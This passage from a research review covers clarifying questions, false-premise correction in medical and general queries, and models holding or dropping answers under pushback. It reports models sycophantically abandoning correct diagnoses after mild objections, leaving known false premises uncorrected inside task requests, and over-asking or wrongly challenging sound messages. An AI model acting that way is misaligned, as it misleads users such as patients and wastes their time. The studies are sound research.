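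People sometimes answer every reading of a question instead of asking which one was meant. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" Participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when there were eight drinks and no clue about the customer's taste, and more likely to list all the drinks when there were only four. Similarly, a model asked who won the US Open can name both champions in one sentence. This becomes tiring when there are many readings or the answers are long.

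In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Their ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two cabinets instead of one, but hardly rose again with a third. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the results with expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. This is the same as the value of a perfect reply, which was 0.3 in the first US Open example. People seem to weigh both uncertainty and stakes, but in this experiment the stakes mattered far less than the formula suggests.

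### One question or several

A single question is enough if one detail determines the answer. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when a model needs several details. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most problems, the researchers know which details are missing, so they can measure coverage, the share of cases in which the model obtained every missing detail before answering.

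The number of questions can depend on the replies. Suppose an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A model may need to ask whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. But if it has gills, it must be the shark, and the model doesn't need to ask the other two questions.

Models could detect that something was missing but not how much. In the logic problems, they called an incomplete problem complete less than 1% of the time. When two details were missing, though, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set of missing details in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling the models how many details were missing helped only a little. They could solve the logic problems once they had the missing facts, so their failures came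 from not asking for those facts.

A poor first question did little harm if the second question found a needed detail. For 12 of 14 models, coverage was then within 5 percentage points of what they reached after a good first question. When more details were missing, it mattered more that the model kept asking useful questions.

Huang and colleagues also compared asking several questions in one message with spreading them over several turns. With the same total number of questions, spreading them out usually gave better coverage in logic and biology, because the model could use each reply to choose the next question. The exception was maths problems, where models limited to asking for one quantity per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

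The order of questions matters too. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a patient has arm pain. The model asks where it is worst, and the patient says the hand. The model then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold and, after a "no", whether they click or catch when they bend. A "yes" points to trigger finger. If the pain had been in the forearm, the question about cold fingers would have been a waste. In tasks like this, models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer right answers, even when they eventually got all the information they needed.

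These results suggest combining questions only when the answer to one doesn't affect the need for another. Someone who wants a laptop can state a budget and a screen size in the same message, but a diagnosis usually needs separate turns. However, Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, and a real user may prefer three short questions at once to three rounds of waiting.

A system that looks only one question ahead can also stop too soon. Suppose the right answer is "yes" if two details match and "no" if they differ, and each detail is equally likely to take either of two values. Learning one detail leaves the model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, so neither question seems worth asking, but learning both raises that chance to 100%. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking both is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate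 only one question ahead because looking further takes much more computation.

### What questions cost the user

Most of this research uses a made-up penalty for asking a question. Zou and colleagues instead measured how real people reacted to a shopping system that asked yes-or-no questions until it found the product they had in mind. Participants could stop at any time. The system corrected wrong replies from one group without telling them, and used another group's replies unchanged.

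| | Replies corrected | Replies used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Average time per question | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The time adds up to roughly 80 seconds per product in one group and a little over two minutes in the other. People may have minded the lack of progress more than the time. Each question took about the same time to answer in both groups, but wrong replies misled the system, and more people got tired or found the questions irrelevant. So the burden of a question isn't fixed at 0.1 or any other number, because the tenth question bothers users more than the first if they can't see that the earlier ones helped.

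These figures probably overstate most people's patience. The participants were experienced crowdworkers who received $2.50 for the study, and the system showed them an updated set of products after every reply. Someone who types a quick question into a chatbot gets neither the payment nor the updated products. Even though they were paid, about half of the participants said they were willing to answer only 6 to 10 questions.

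On the other hand, a question can save effort. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described what they wanted to see in their feeds either in an interview with a language model or by filling in a structured form on their own. The interview took longer, but people felt less rushed (2.8 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 20) and slightly less frustrated (3.4 against 4.0). People using the form had more trouble working out what to say. A few complained that the interviewer was slow to respond.

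A wrong or unsuitable answer also takes time to read. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared an assistant that asked clarifying questions with one that didn't, and people spent more than 50 seconds on average reviewing a response in both conditions. Spending seven seconds on a question therefore saves time if it spares the user from reviewing a second answer.

Services with many users can look for signs of irritation in their logs. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) treats quickly leaving a search result or soon entering a similar query as a sign of dissatisfaction. Chat services could similarly count how often people rephrase a request or abandon a conversation after a clarifying question.

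### Answering too early and asking too long

Language models are fairly good at writing questions. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that questions written by language models led to better search results than questions written by people. Models have more trouble deciding when to ask and when to stop.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested this decision with 6,120 short conversations. They started with 1,020 ambiguous requests and wrote six versions of each, with a different kind of user in each one. One user gives a precise reply and another refuses to clarify, and in both cases the model should normally go ahead and answer. The other four are vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong, and the model should normally ask again. At each turn, the model chose between asking and answering. These are some of the percentages of correct choices,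 all for models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 14.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. Qwen-2.5-7B did so after almost two-thirds of the vague replies. Several models also did so on the first turn, when every request was still ambiguous, including GPT-4.1 (22% of requests) and DeepSeek-V3 (35%). But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made the opposite mistake, often asking another question after a precise reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash also kept asking 85% of the users who had refused to clarify. The test offered the models an explicit choice between asking and answering, which may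 be why they asked far more than chatbots do in ordinary use.

The paper also reports that models get worse as the conversation goes on. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. This drop seems to come largely from the scoring method. For all ten models, the second-turn figure is almost exactly the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy across the six kinds of user. For GPT-4.1, that is 0.777 × 0.721 = 0.56. A conversation therefore appears to count as correct only if the model made the right choice on both turns, and such a score falls even if the model is equally accurate on every turn.

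Luo and colleagues improved the choices with ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into steps and has the model guess what kind of user it is talking to. Average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 88.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 71.2% to 88.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The value of a question depends on the reply, so it makes sense to consider how useful that reply is likely to be. But in this test the kind of user largely determines the right choice, so a model that guesses it correctly has little left to work out. The gain would probably be smaller with real people, who don't fall into the test's six types.

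### Scoring the whole conversation

ClarifyMT-Bench doesn't penalize questions, so a model can do well with vague users by continuing to ask indefinitely. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, which combines the result and a penalty for asking in one score. Each case has an ambiguous request and a hidden intent. For example, a user asks who the main actors are in *Red Dust*, a title shared by several films. The model can ask anything in its own words, and a program matches each question to a detail that separates the possible intents, such as the year, or marks it as unsupported if it matches none. GPT-5 Nano plays the user. The model has to answer after at most five turns of questions.

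The score for a conversation is

reward = success − cost − penalties

The model scores 1 for success if it settles on the hidden intent and 0 if it doesn't. It loses points in proportion to the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it produces. It also loses points for asking unsupported or unnecessary questions and for failing to answer within the limit. The same happens when the user's reply is uncertain, contradictory or off topic, so a model can lose points for a good question that got a bad reply.

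Ta and colleagues also calculate regret, which is how far the model's reward falls short of that of a reference planner, a program that works directly with the list of possible intents and details. They then divide it by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A result of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means that its questions left it no better off than answering at once. The results on questions about general knowledge include:

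| Model | Success | Turns of questions | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | below −4 | about 9 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent about equally often, but Llama 4 Scout took almost twice as many turns and lost nearly all the benefit of asking. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest normalised regret, achieved less than half of the possible improvement over answering immediately.

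K2-Think V2's terrible score is mostly due to how much it wrote. It used about 3.4 times as many turns as GPT-4.1, but about 40 times as many tokens. A user who could ignore most of that text might not find the model nearly so bad. If the score penalized turns instead of tokens, K2-Think V2 would still come last of these four, but by much less.

Ta and colleagues also tested two models with less helpful users. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in 71% of cases with cooperative users and in 67% with either vague or contradictory ones. Its questions took 1.1 turns with cooperative users, 2.0 with vague ones and 2.3 with contradictory ones, while its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and 0.40. With contradictory users its normalised regret was 1.00, so by this measure it did no better than if it had answered at once. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded about 77% of the time with all three kinds of user. Its turns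 also rose, from 1.6 to 2.0 and 2.5, but its reward fell only from 0.56 to 0.53 and 0.49. It asked more than Qwen 3.5 Flash when users were helpful, which made it look less efficient, but it performed better when they weren't.

RegretBench favours models that ask. It excludes questions with one dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for, and makes all the remaining intents equally likely. It therefore wouldn't detect a model that annoyed people by asking about every message, including clear ones. Despite this advantage, three models gained little or nothing from asking on 377 requests for product recommendations. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash had 1.07, and Grok 4.1 Fast had 2.01 after asking for almost three turns.

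## Finding and correcting false claims in a message

A user's confirmation can't settle whether a claim about the world is true, so the model has to find false premises itself, check them against other evidence, and correct them before they affect the answer.

### From message to corrected answer

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer-Myth*, collected 585 patient questions that rest on a false belief about cancer. In one, a person who was diagnosed with breast cancer five years ago and had six rounds of chemotherapy still has severe knee pain and asks when "this chemotherapy pain" will end. The person doesn't state that chemotherapy is causing the pain, but the question makes sense only if it is. A model can handle such a message in four steps.

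1. Extract. The model lists each claim that the message states or presupposes: the diagnosis, the six rounds, the knee pain, and chemotherapy as its cause.
2. Check. It compares each claim with its own knowledge or with retrieved sources, and compares the claims with one another. Only the patient or their records can settle the first three. The fourth is doubtful, because the diagnosis was five years ago and knees hurt for many other reasons.
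3. Correct. It tells the patient that something else may be causing the pain, and explains why.
4. Answer the need. The patient wants the pain to stop. A forecast of when chemotherapy pain fades would answer the question as worded and could delay a useful examination.

Presupposed claims are easier to miss than stated ones. One way to find them is to negate the sentence and check what it still assumes. "This chemotherapy pain will end" and "This chemotherapy pain will never end" both assume that chemotherapy is the cause, so that assumption needs its own line in the list. The model only needs to correct errors that would change the answer or that the user is likely to act on or pass on to others.

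In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built DEDUCE, a system that follows a similar procedure. It splits the message into the smallest claims that can be true or false on their own, then checks whether each is true and whether any two contradict each other. A message with five claims needs five truth checks and ten comparisons. DEDUCE then drafts a plan for the reply, criticises it as a reviewer, and settles any disagreement as an arbiter before writing the answer.

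To measure how errors affect accuracy, Wang and colleagues wrote sound and faulty questions from the same background information. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 75% of the sound questions correctly. Its accuracy was 45% when the question contradicted itself, 25% when it combined several errors, and 15% when it had a single false premise. A contradiction is probably easier to notice because both conflicting statements are in the text, while a single false premise can look plausible.

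On a set of questions with errors of all three kinds, Llama 3.1 8B accepted or ignored the error 57% of the time. DEDUCE cut this to 11% and raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 70%. Larger models gained less because they started higher. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 65% to 83% and DeepSeek-V3's from 70% to 85%, with answers three to four times as long.

The planning step mattered more than the written diagnosis of the errors. Without the diagnosis, Llama's accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, but without the plan it fell to 45%. On another set of false-premise questions, telling Llama to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 44% to 31%. Wang and colleagues think the model reasoned from the false claim and made the error worse.

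DEDUCE relies on the model's own knowledge, so it can't find an error that the model shares. Its main results also don't include a false-alarm rate, which is how often the system "corrects" a message that had no errors. Other studies suggest this rate can be high.

### Correct alone, wrong in a task

A model that corrects a false claim presented alone may leave the same claim uncorrected, and build on it, when it is part of a routine task request. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this correction suppression in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 false premises, such as wrong dates, invented events and misattributed achievements, and reviewed each one by hand.

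In one example, a user asked for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", and DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. In the other version, the user was writing a literature review and wanted formal academic prose in LaTeX, a typesetting format, with nothing beyond what they had outlined. This time DeepSeek-V3.2 placed the car's "public debut" in 2008. The claim was part of a request in both versions, including the one that presented it "alone", and only the wording around it differed.

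These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in a task | Accepted as fact in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.1's 10.0% in the third column is the share of premises that it corrected when they were presented alone and then never fully accepted in any task wording. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten wordings for each premise and counted the premise as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of them. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that the model corrected one task request in ten.

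The last column comes from a separate test that combined all the parts of the task wording and seems to have used one wording per premise. In that test, GPT-5.1 stated the falsehood as fact 30% of the time, less often than Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. The counting rule explains most of the gap between the two measures. If a model has a 4% chance of accepting a premise each time, the probability that it will accept it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's suppression rate of 31%. The same calculation with GPT-5.1's 30% gives 97%, and its actual rate was 90%. Repeated attempts are a fair way to test whether a model can fail on a premise, but the 30% is a better guide to how often GPT-5.1 will fail on a single request of this kind.

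The requests also discouraged comment with phrases such as "no disclaimers needed" and "just tell me directly", so a model that adds no correction is partly doing as the user asked. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of such phrases. With a 50-word limit and no such phrase, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the premises. It accepted 61% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and 90% when the user wanted everything stated as fact without caveats. When the user told it to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise, it accepted only 38%, perhaps because the instruction resembled an attack.

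Details about the user's job or project had almost no effect, but a word limit mattered. Gemini accepted 39.5% of premises with a limit of 3,000 words, but only 14.7% with no limit. Lack of room can't fully explain the difference, because 3,000 words leaves plenty of space for a correction. A model may interpret a limit as a request for only the finished product.

Many people want text that they can paste straight into a document, so any error the model leaves in the text ends up in the document too. If a request contains a wrong date, the model can write the passage with the right date and add one line outside it to point out the change. If it corrects the date without mentioning it, which Chen and colleagues also count as a correction, the user keeps the false belief and may put the wrong date back.

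Some of the premises are a poor test of what models know. One appears in a question about the advantages of Gemini 4.5 over GPT-6.5, neither of which existed. A model can't tell from its training data which products came out later, so its "correction" of the only claim in the question may be a guess. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of the premises about invented product versions, but only 28% of those that credited someone with the wrong achievement.

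### Whether the model registers the error

Chen and colleagues argue that a model registers the error in a false claim even when it goes along with the claim. Their evidence comes from 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task. Over the words of the false claim, the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each word) were nearly identical in the two versions, with a similarity above 0.99 out of 1. The model's surprisal at those words, a measure of how improbable it rated them, also correlated strongly between the versions, at 0.96.

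The versions differed at the end of the prompt, where the model computes its first word. Their hidden states diverged there in the middle of the network's 32 layers. In the early layers, the model's attention to the claim was only about 0.6 times as strong in the task version as in the lone version. In the late layers it was 2 to 2.3 times as strong, but according to Chen and colleagues, the model's compliance was already determined by then.

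The similarity over the claim is weak evidence. A language model of this type processes text from left to right, so the hidden states at the claim can't depend on anything after it. In these prompts, much of the task wording comes after the claim, so the states would be similar whether or not the model had detected an error. The measure of surprise has the same problem. It also needs a comparison with true claims, because a model can assign an equally low probability to a true but unusual sentence.

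An experiment that changed the hidden states is more convincing. Chen and colleagues took 30 other pairs of prompts and averaged the difference between the states that led to correction and those that led to compliance. When they added this average difference to layer 11 while the model was answering, it corrected 58% of the 134 premises, counting partial corrections. In a smaller test, it corrected only 10% when they added random numbers instead. The model evidently still had the knowledge and could use it. The simpler remedy of telling the model to look for factual errors led it to correct 20.5%.

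Altering the hidden states also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 78% to 61%, so it isn't yet a practical fix. A gentler method, which strengthens the model's representation of the suspect words, corrected 33% without that loss. Chen and colleagues examined only Qwen's internals for signs that it registers errors, so GPT-5.1 may fail for a different reason.

### What patients take for granted

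In medicine, a user may act on a false belief that the model doesn't correct. One question in Cancer-Myth comes from someone whose 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have told her that at this stage "no treatment will be done", and the family asks what to expect. A typical model reply offers sympathy and describes palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to cure the disease. But doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it, and after such a reply the family may give up on treatment.

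GPT-5, the best model in the study, fully corrected the false belief in 42.1% of the questions, compared with 41.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are low partly because of how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions. They had language models write questions around 994 common myths and kept those that an earlier model, such as GPT-4o, had answered without correcting the myth. Cancer specialists then checked the questions. Because of this selection, the scores don't show how often models miss false beliefs in ordinary questions.

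Medical knowledge wasn't enough for the models to catch false claims. Three cancer specialists had rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 25 real questions at 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for answers by medical social workers, but they noticed that models often left misunderstandings uncorrected. All the models did badly on questions that assumed no treatment exists or a side effect is inevitable, such as those assuming that everyone with colorectal cancer needs a permanent colostomy bag.

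Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, used real questions instead. They used GPT-5 to search 33,090 exchanges on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public, and found 1,103 in which the clinician had answered a different question from the one the patient asked. A typical reason was that the question assumed something false or unsafe. They then gave 100 of these questions to five models and measured whether each model addressed any of the false assumptions and whether it still gave the advice the clinician had avoided giving.

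| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still answered on it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61% of cases, because the two figures add up to 161%. In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin says her injured toe is red and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs a doctor to see it promptly, because infections in diabetic feet can spread fast. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, but then explained how to remove it.

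The scoring is strict, since any description of splinter removal counts against a model, no matter how strong its warning is. But the warnings were sometimes easy to miss. Physicians read ten replies in which GPT-5 had addressed the false assumption, and in three of them the correction made up at most 5% of the text.

Better detection alone would not solve this. When Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, Claude Opus 4.5 still relied on them in 33% of its answers and GPT-5 in 60%. This agrees with the DEDUCE result that planning the reply mattered more than writing down the errors. After finding a false premise, a model also has to drop the question built on it and address the user's underlying need.

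Adding five retrieved medical passages to each question reduced how often GPT-5 addressed a false assumption from 88% of cases to 75%, and how often MedGemma did from 71% to 36%. But it also made all five models less likely to give the unsafe answer. Passages chosen to match the patient's question may discuss splinters without mentioning that this patient shouldn't touch hers. A system could instead search separately for each doubtful claim it has extracted, though Sambara and colleagues did not test this.

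### When sound messages get challenged

A developer can tell a model to watch for false premises. Zhu and colleagues used an automatic method to write and refine such a warning. They tested it on Cancer-Myth and on 150 questions that models had flagged as containing a false belief but in which physicians found none. They report that warnings raised the correction rate to 80% but also led models to find false premises in 41% of the sound questions.

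Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages contain a false premise. At these rates, the model catches 80 of them but also challenges 369 (41%) of the 900 sound messages. Only 80 of its 449 challenges (18%) are justified, so users would usually be right to ignore its corrections.

The 80% and 41% come from different models, so the calculation is worth repeating with the detailed results. The table also includes a team of GPT-4o copies that discuss the case in the role of doctors, with an extra member that looks for false premises.

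| System | False premises caught, of 100 | Sound messages challenged, of 900 | Challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 36 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with warning | 88 | 288 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 108 | 10% |
| GPT-4o with warning | 68 | 369 | 16% |
| GPT-4o team with monitor | 81 | 585 | 12% |

With the warning, Gemini catches 47 more false premises but makes 252 more wrong challenges, about five for each extra catch. The warning therefore helps overall only if missing a false premise does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong challenge. That may well be true when a family is about to turn down cancer treatment, but it is unlikely when someone has a film's release year wrong. The warning also lowered Gemini's scores on five other medical tests by about 4% to 15% of their original values.

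The share of challenges that are justified depends on how common false premises are. On the forum that Sambara and colleagues used, clinicians redirected about 3% of questions. At that rate, Gemini with the warning would catch 29 false premises in 1,000 messages and wrongly challenge 309 sound ones, so only 9% of its challenges would be justified. The share of questions with a false belief may be higher than 3%, because busy clinicians probably let some errors pass.

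However, these false-alarm rates may not hold for ordinary messages. The 150 sound questions in the test set were written by a model asked to include a false belief in each, so they look more suspicious than most questions do. If a model challenged only 5% of 900 ordinary sound messages and still caught 80 of the 100 false premises, it would make 45 wrong challenges, and 64% of its challenges would be justified. Even specialists sometimes disagree about what counts as a false belief. All three physicians gave the same verdict on 83% of a sample of 90 questions.

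The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes a model worse at answering questions in general. It finds a trade-off between accuracy on sound questions and accuracy on false-premise questions in two general collections, one of common web searches and one of Reddit questions. A developer who tests a checking system only on false premises will therefore tend to choose one that challenges sound questions too often.

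### Correcting outright or asking about the source

When a user's claim is true, a model does more harm by flatly denying it than by asking where it came from. The denial is itself a hallucination and may talk the user out of a correct belief, while the question takes a few seconds to answer. None of the tests above scores such questions, so the argument for asking them relies mainly on reasoning about what each kind of claim needs.

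| The user's claim | What could settle it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla Model S launched in 2008 | Well-documented facts | Correct it and give the right year |
| Two companies merged last week | A search | Search, or say that the model can't confirm it |
| A lump in the armpit is lymphoma | Whether a doctor has diagnosed it | Ask |
| "They" said that a relative's cancer won't be treated | Who said it, and why | Ask |
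| A smart ring showed a resting heart rate of 20 | A second measurement | Say that the reading is implausible and ask about symptoms |

A model should correct a claim about the world outright when the evidence against it is strong. The user's source doesn't change the year of the Model S, so asking "where did you read that?" would only delay the correction. It might also sound like an accusation.

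Asking the user is better than correcting a claim immediately when the claim could be true for that user. In the lymphoma question from Cancer-Myth, the advice came from the mother's companions, so the model can correct it immediately and suggest that she see a specialist. If the message said only that "they" had ruled out treatment, the model would need to ask who "they" were, because her cancer doctor might have a good reason that the message leaves out, such as another serious illness. If the doctor had ruled it out, the model could explain the usual options and suggest questions for the doctor, without declaring the doctor wrong.

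Sambara and colleagues use an example similar to the armpit one, in which someone finds a small bump, is terrified, and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. A model that lists chemotherapy and radiation treats the person's fear as a diagnosis. The physicians who reviewed the replies found that models tended to accept the user's assumed diagnosis without first asking about the symptoms. Clinicians in the same dataset often asked for more information when they were uncertain.

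In Sambara and colleagues' heart-rate example, the clinician points out that a person with a resting heart rate of 20 would be unresponsive, so the ring is probably wrong. The model can say this with confidence, but because it can't see the patient, it should also ask about fainting or chest pain and advise urgent care if either is present.

As with any clarifying question, asking about the source makes sense only if the answer could change the reply, and urgent advice comes first.

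### False premises that arrive late

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a false claim appears partway through a conversation about a picture, using 1,080 images with ten questions each. The first three questions describe an object correctly, for example as a train. The other seven call it something else, such as a bus, whatever the model replies. The user never argues for the wrong description, though a real user might after being corrected.

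Across 20 models, the average correction rate was about 56% when the user named the wrong object, 41% when they got a visible property such as the colour wrong, and 15% when they got the location wrong. When Ma and colleagues tried other wrong words, the rate for location was still much lower than the other two, but the gap between object and property did not persist, so it may depend on which words they chose.

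When a user repeated an error, some models kept correcting it at about the same rate, while others corrected it much less often after the first time. A lower rate isn't always a fault. In one dialogue, the user called a pickup truck a sedan and asked which way it was facing. GPT-5.4 correctly answered "toward the left". Qwen3.6-Plus gave the same direction but first pointed out that the vehicle was a pickup. The error matters if the user is filling in an insurance claim, but not if they only want to know the direction.

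Ma and colleagues count a reply as a correction if it uses the right description, even if it doesn't point out the mistake. This kind of correction suits a repeated error, because a model can point out the mistake once and then keep using the right description, such as "the train". Like an implicit confirmation, it takes no extra turn, but the user may not notice the changed wording.

On the three turns with accurate descriptions, models made a false correction only about 1% of the time, far less often than in Cancer-Myth. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these descriptions were plainly correct and the models had no instructions to look for errors. The models also had the picture to check against, whereas a model checking a medical claim often has only what it learned in training.

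The test can't show whether a false premise is harder to correct because it arrives late. Every conversation starts with three turns without a false premise, so there is no matching case in which the error comes first. The earlier turns might help, since the user has already called the object a train three times and the model can detect the contradiction from the text alone.

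## Weighing the user's replies and objections

When a model asks a question or corrects a claim, the user's reply can be wrong too. Eze-Nliam and colleagues found heart patients who misreported their own heart attacks. People also contradict themselves, guess when they don't know, and insist on things that aren't true, so each question a model asks can bring in an error as well as useful information.

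### Replies that don't add up

*MedDialBench* (2026), a test with simulated patients, distinguishes patients who give false information from those who withhold true information. In one version, a patient with positional vertigo (brief dizzy spells set off by moving the head) invents slurred speech and blurred vision, which point toward a small stroke. In another, the patient hides how short the spells are. A good follow-up question may bring out the duration, but if the patient sticks to the invented symptoms, the model has little evidence that they are false.

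Contradictions should be easier to detect, because both statements are in the conversation. In an example from *MedMT-Bench* (2026), the history lists the patient's diarrhoea as "7-8 times", and a later turn lists it as three to four times a day. The illness may have eased, or one of the figures may be wrong. The model should quote both figures and ask about the difference, since the later one isn't necessarily correct.

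Models often fail to weigh the user's replies. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, collected 692 medical dialogues in English and Chinese, some real and some role-played. In each one the patient contradicted themselves, stated a falsehood, diagnosed themselves or resisted care, and a model then wrote the doctor's next reply. Models had particular trouble with contradictions, and tended to adopt one of the two statements without mentioning the other.

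Failures were still fairly rare. GPT-5 had 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 14 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 19, while the small Llama 3.1 8B had 95. Because these patients weren't trying to mislead anyone, the figures are a better guide to ordinary conversations than the pressure tests below. A prompt that described the four kinds of failure cut GPT-4's total from 30 to 1 but raised its needless corrections of ordinary patient statements from 3 to 45. GPT-4o did this counting and agreed with human reviewers only 78% of the time, so small differences mean little.

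A model should also follow up when a user guesses. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models on whole simulated consultations, reports that they often leave uncertain answers unexplored. If a patient replies "I think so" to a question about a penicillin allergy, the model could ask what happened when they last took penicillin. If the patient can't say, the model should treat the allergy as unresolved instead of recording a "yes".

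### Keeping a right answer and giving up a wrong one

Users also dispute answers. The model should keep a right answer when the user wrongly objects and give up a wrong one when the user is right. Anything that makes it more or less likely to change its answers helps with one aim and hurts the other.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, measured how firmly ten models held their answers. They used 897 clinical cases that call for a diagnosis and 1,000 questions about research abstracts, from a collection called PubMedQA, with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". After each answer, another model played a user who pushed back four times. The user was first mildly confused, then repeated a misconception, then offered a personal counterexample, and finally doubted the AI's credibility. Resistance is the share of answers that the model has not changed by a given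 turn. These are the percentages for five of the models:

| Model | Diagnoses kept after 1 pushback | After 4 | PubMedQA answers kept after 1 pushback | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 91.9 | 88.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 53.4 | 15.5 |

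Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more than half of its diagnoses after the mildest pushback, little more than "I am a bit confused". Kim and colleagues noticed that all kinds of models used phrases such as "you raise a valid point". Gemini tended to follow them with "but" and keep its answer, while Claude tended to follow them with "and" and drop it.

Resistance counts every changed answer as a failure, even a change from wrong to right, so a model that never changed its answers would score 100%. GPT-4.1 initially got only 40% of the PubMedQA questions right, so perfect Resistance would have required it to keep its wrong answers to the other 60%. Measuring only how often models accept valid corrections has the opposite flaw, because a model that agrees with everyone would score 100%. A useful test therefore has to report both how often a model keeps right answers and how often it gives up wrong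 ones.

Kim and colleagues do this for PubMedQA with a second measure, the Sticky Incorrect Ratio, which is the share of wrong answers a model keeps through all four pushbacks divided by the share of right answers it keeps. GPT-5 kept 31.6% of its wrong answers but only 11.6% of its right ones, for a ratio of 2.7. GPT-4.1's ratio was 5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the least resistant models, was the only one with a ratio below 1, at 0.7. That ratio and its overall Resistance imply that it kept about 18% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones, which is a small difference.

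Kim and colleagues saw OpenAI's models choose "maybe" and stick to it, which may partly explain the high ratios, because a model can easily defend a wrong "maybe" against any objection. The result is still concerning, since GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its right answers.

### Options that arrive one at a time

A user can lead a model to a wrong answer without arguing. People often work through possibilities in a conversation, asking about one and then another. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on this pattern in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, using multiple-choice questions from MedQA (the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and clinical challenges published in the *JAMA* journals.

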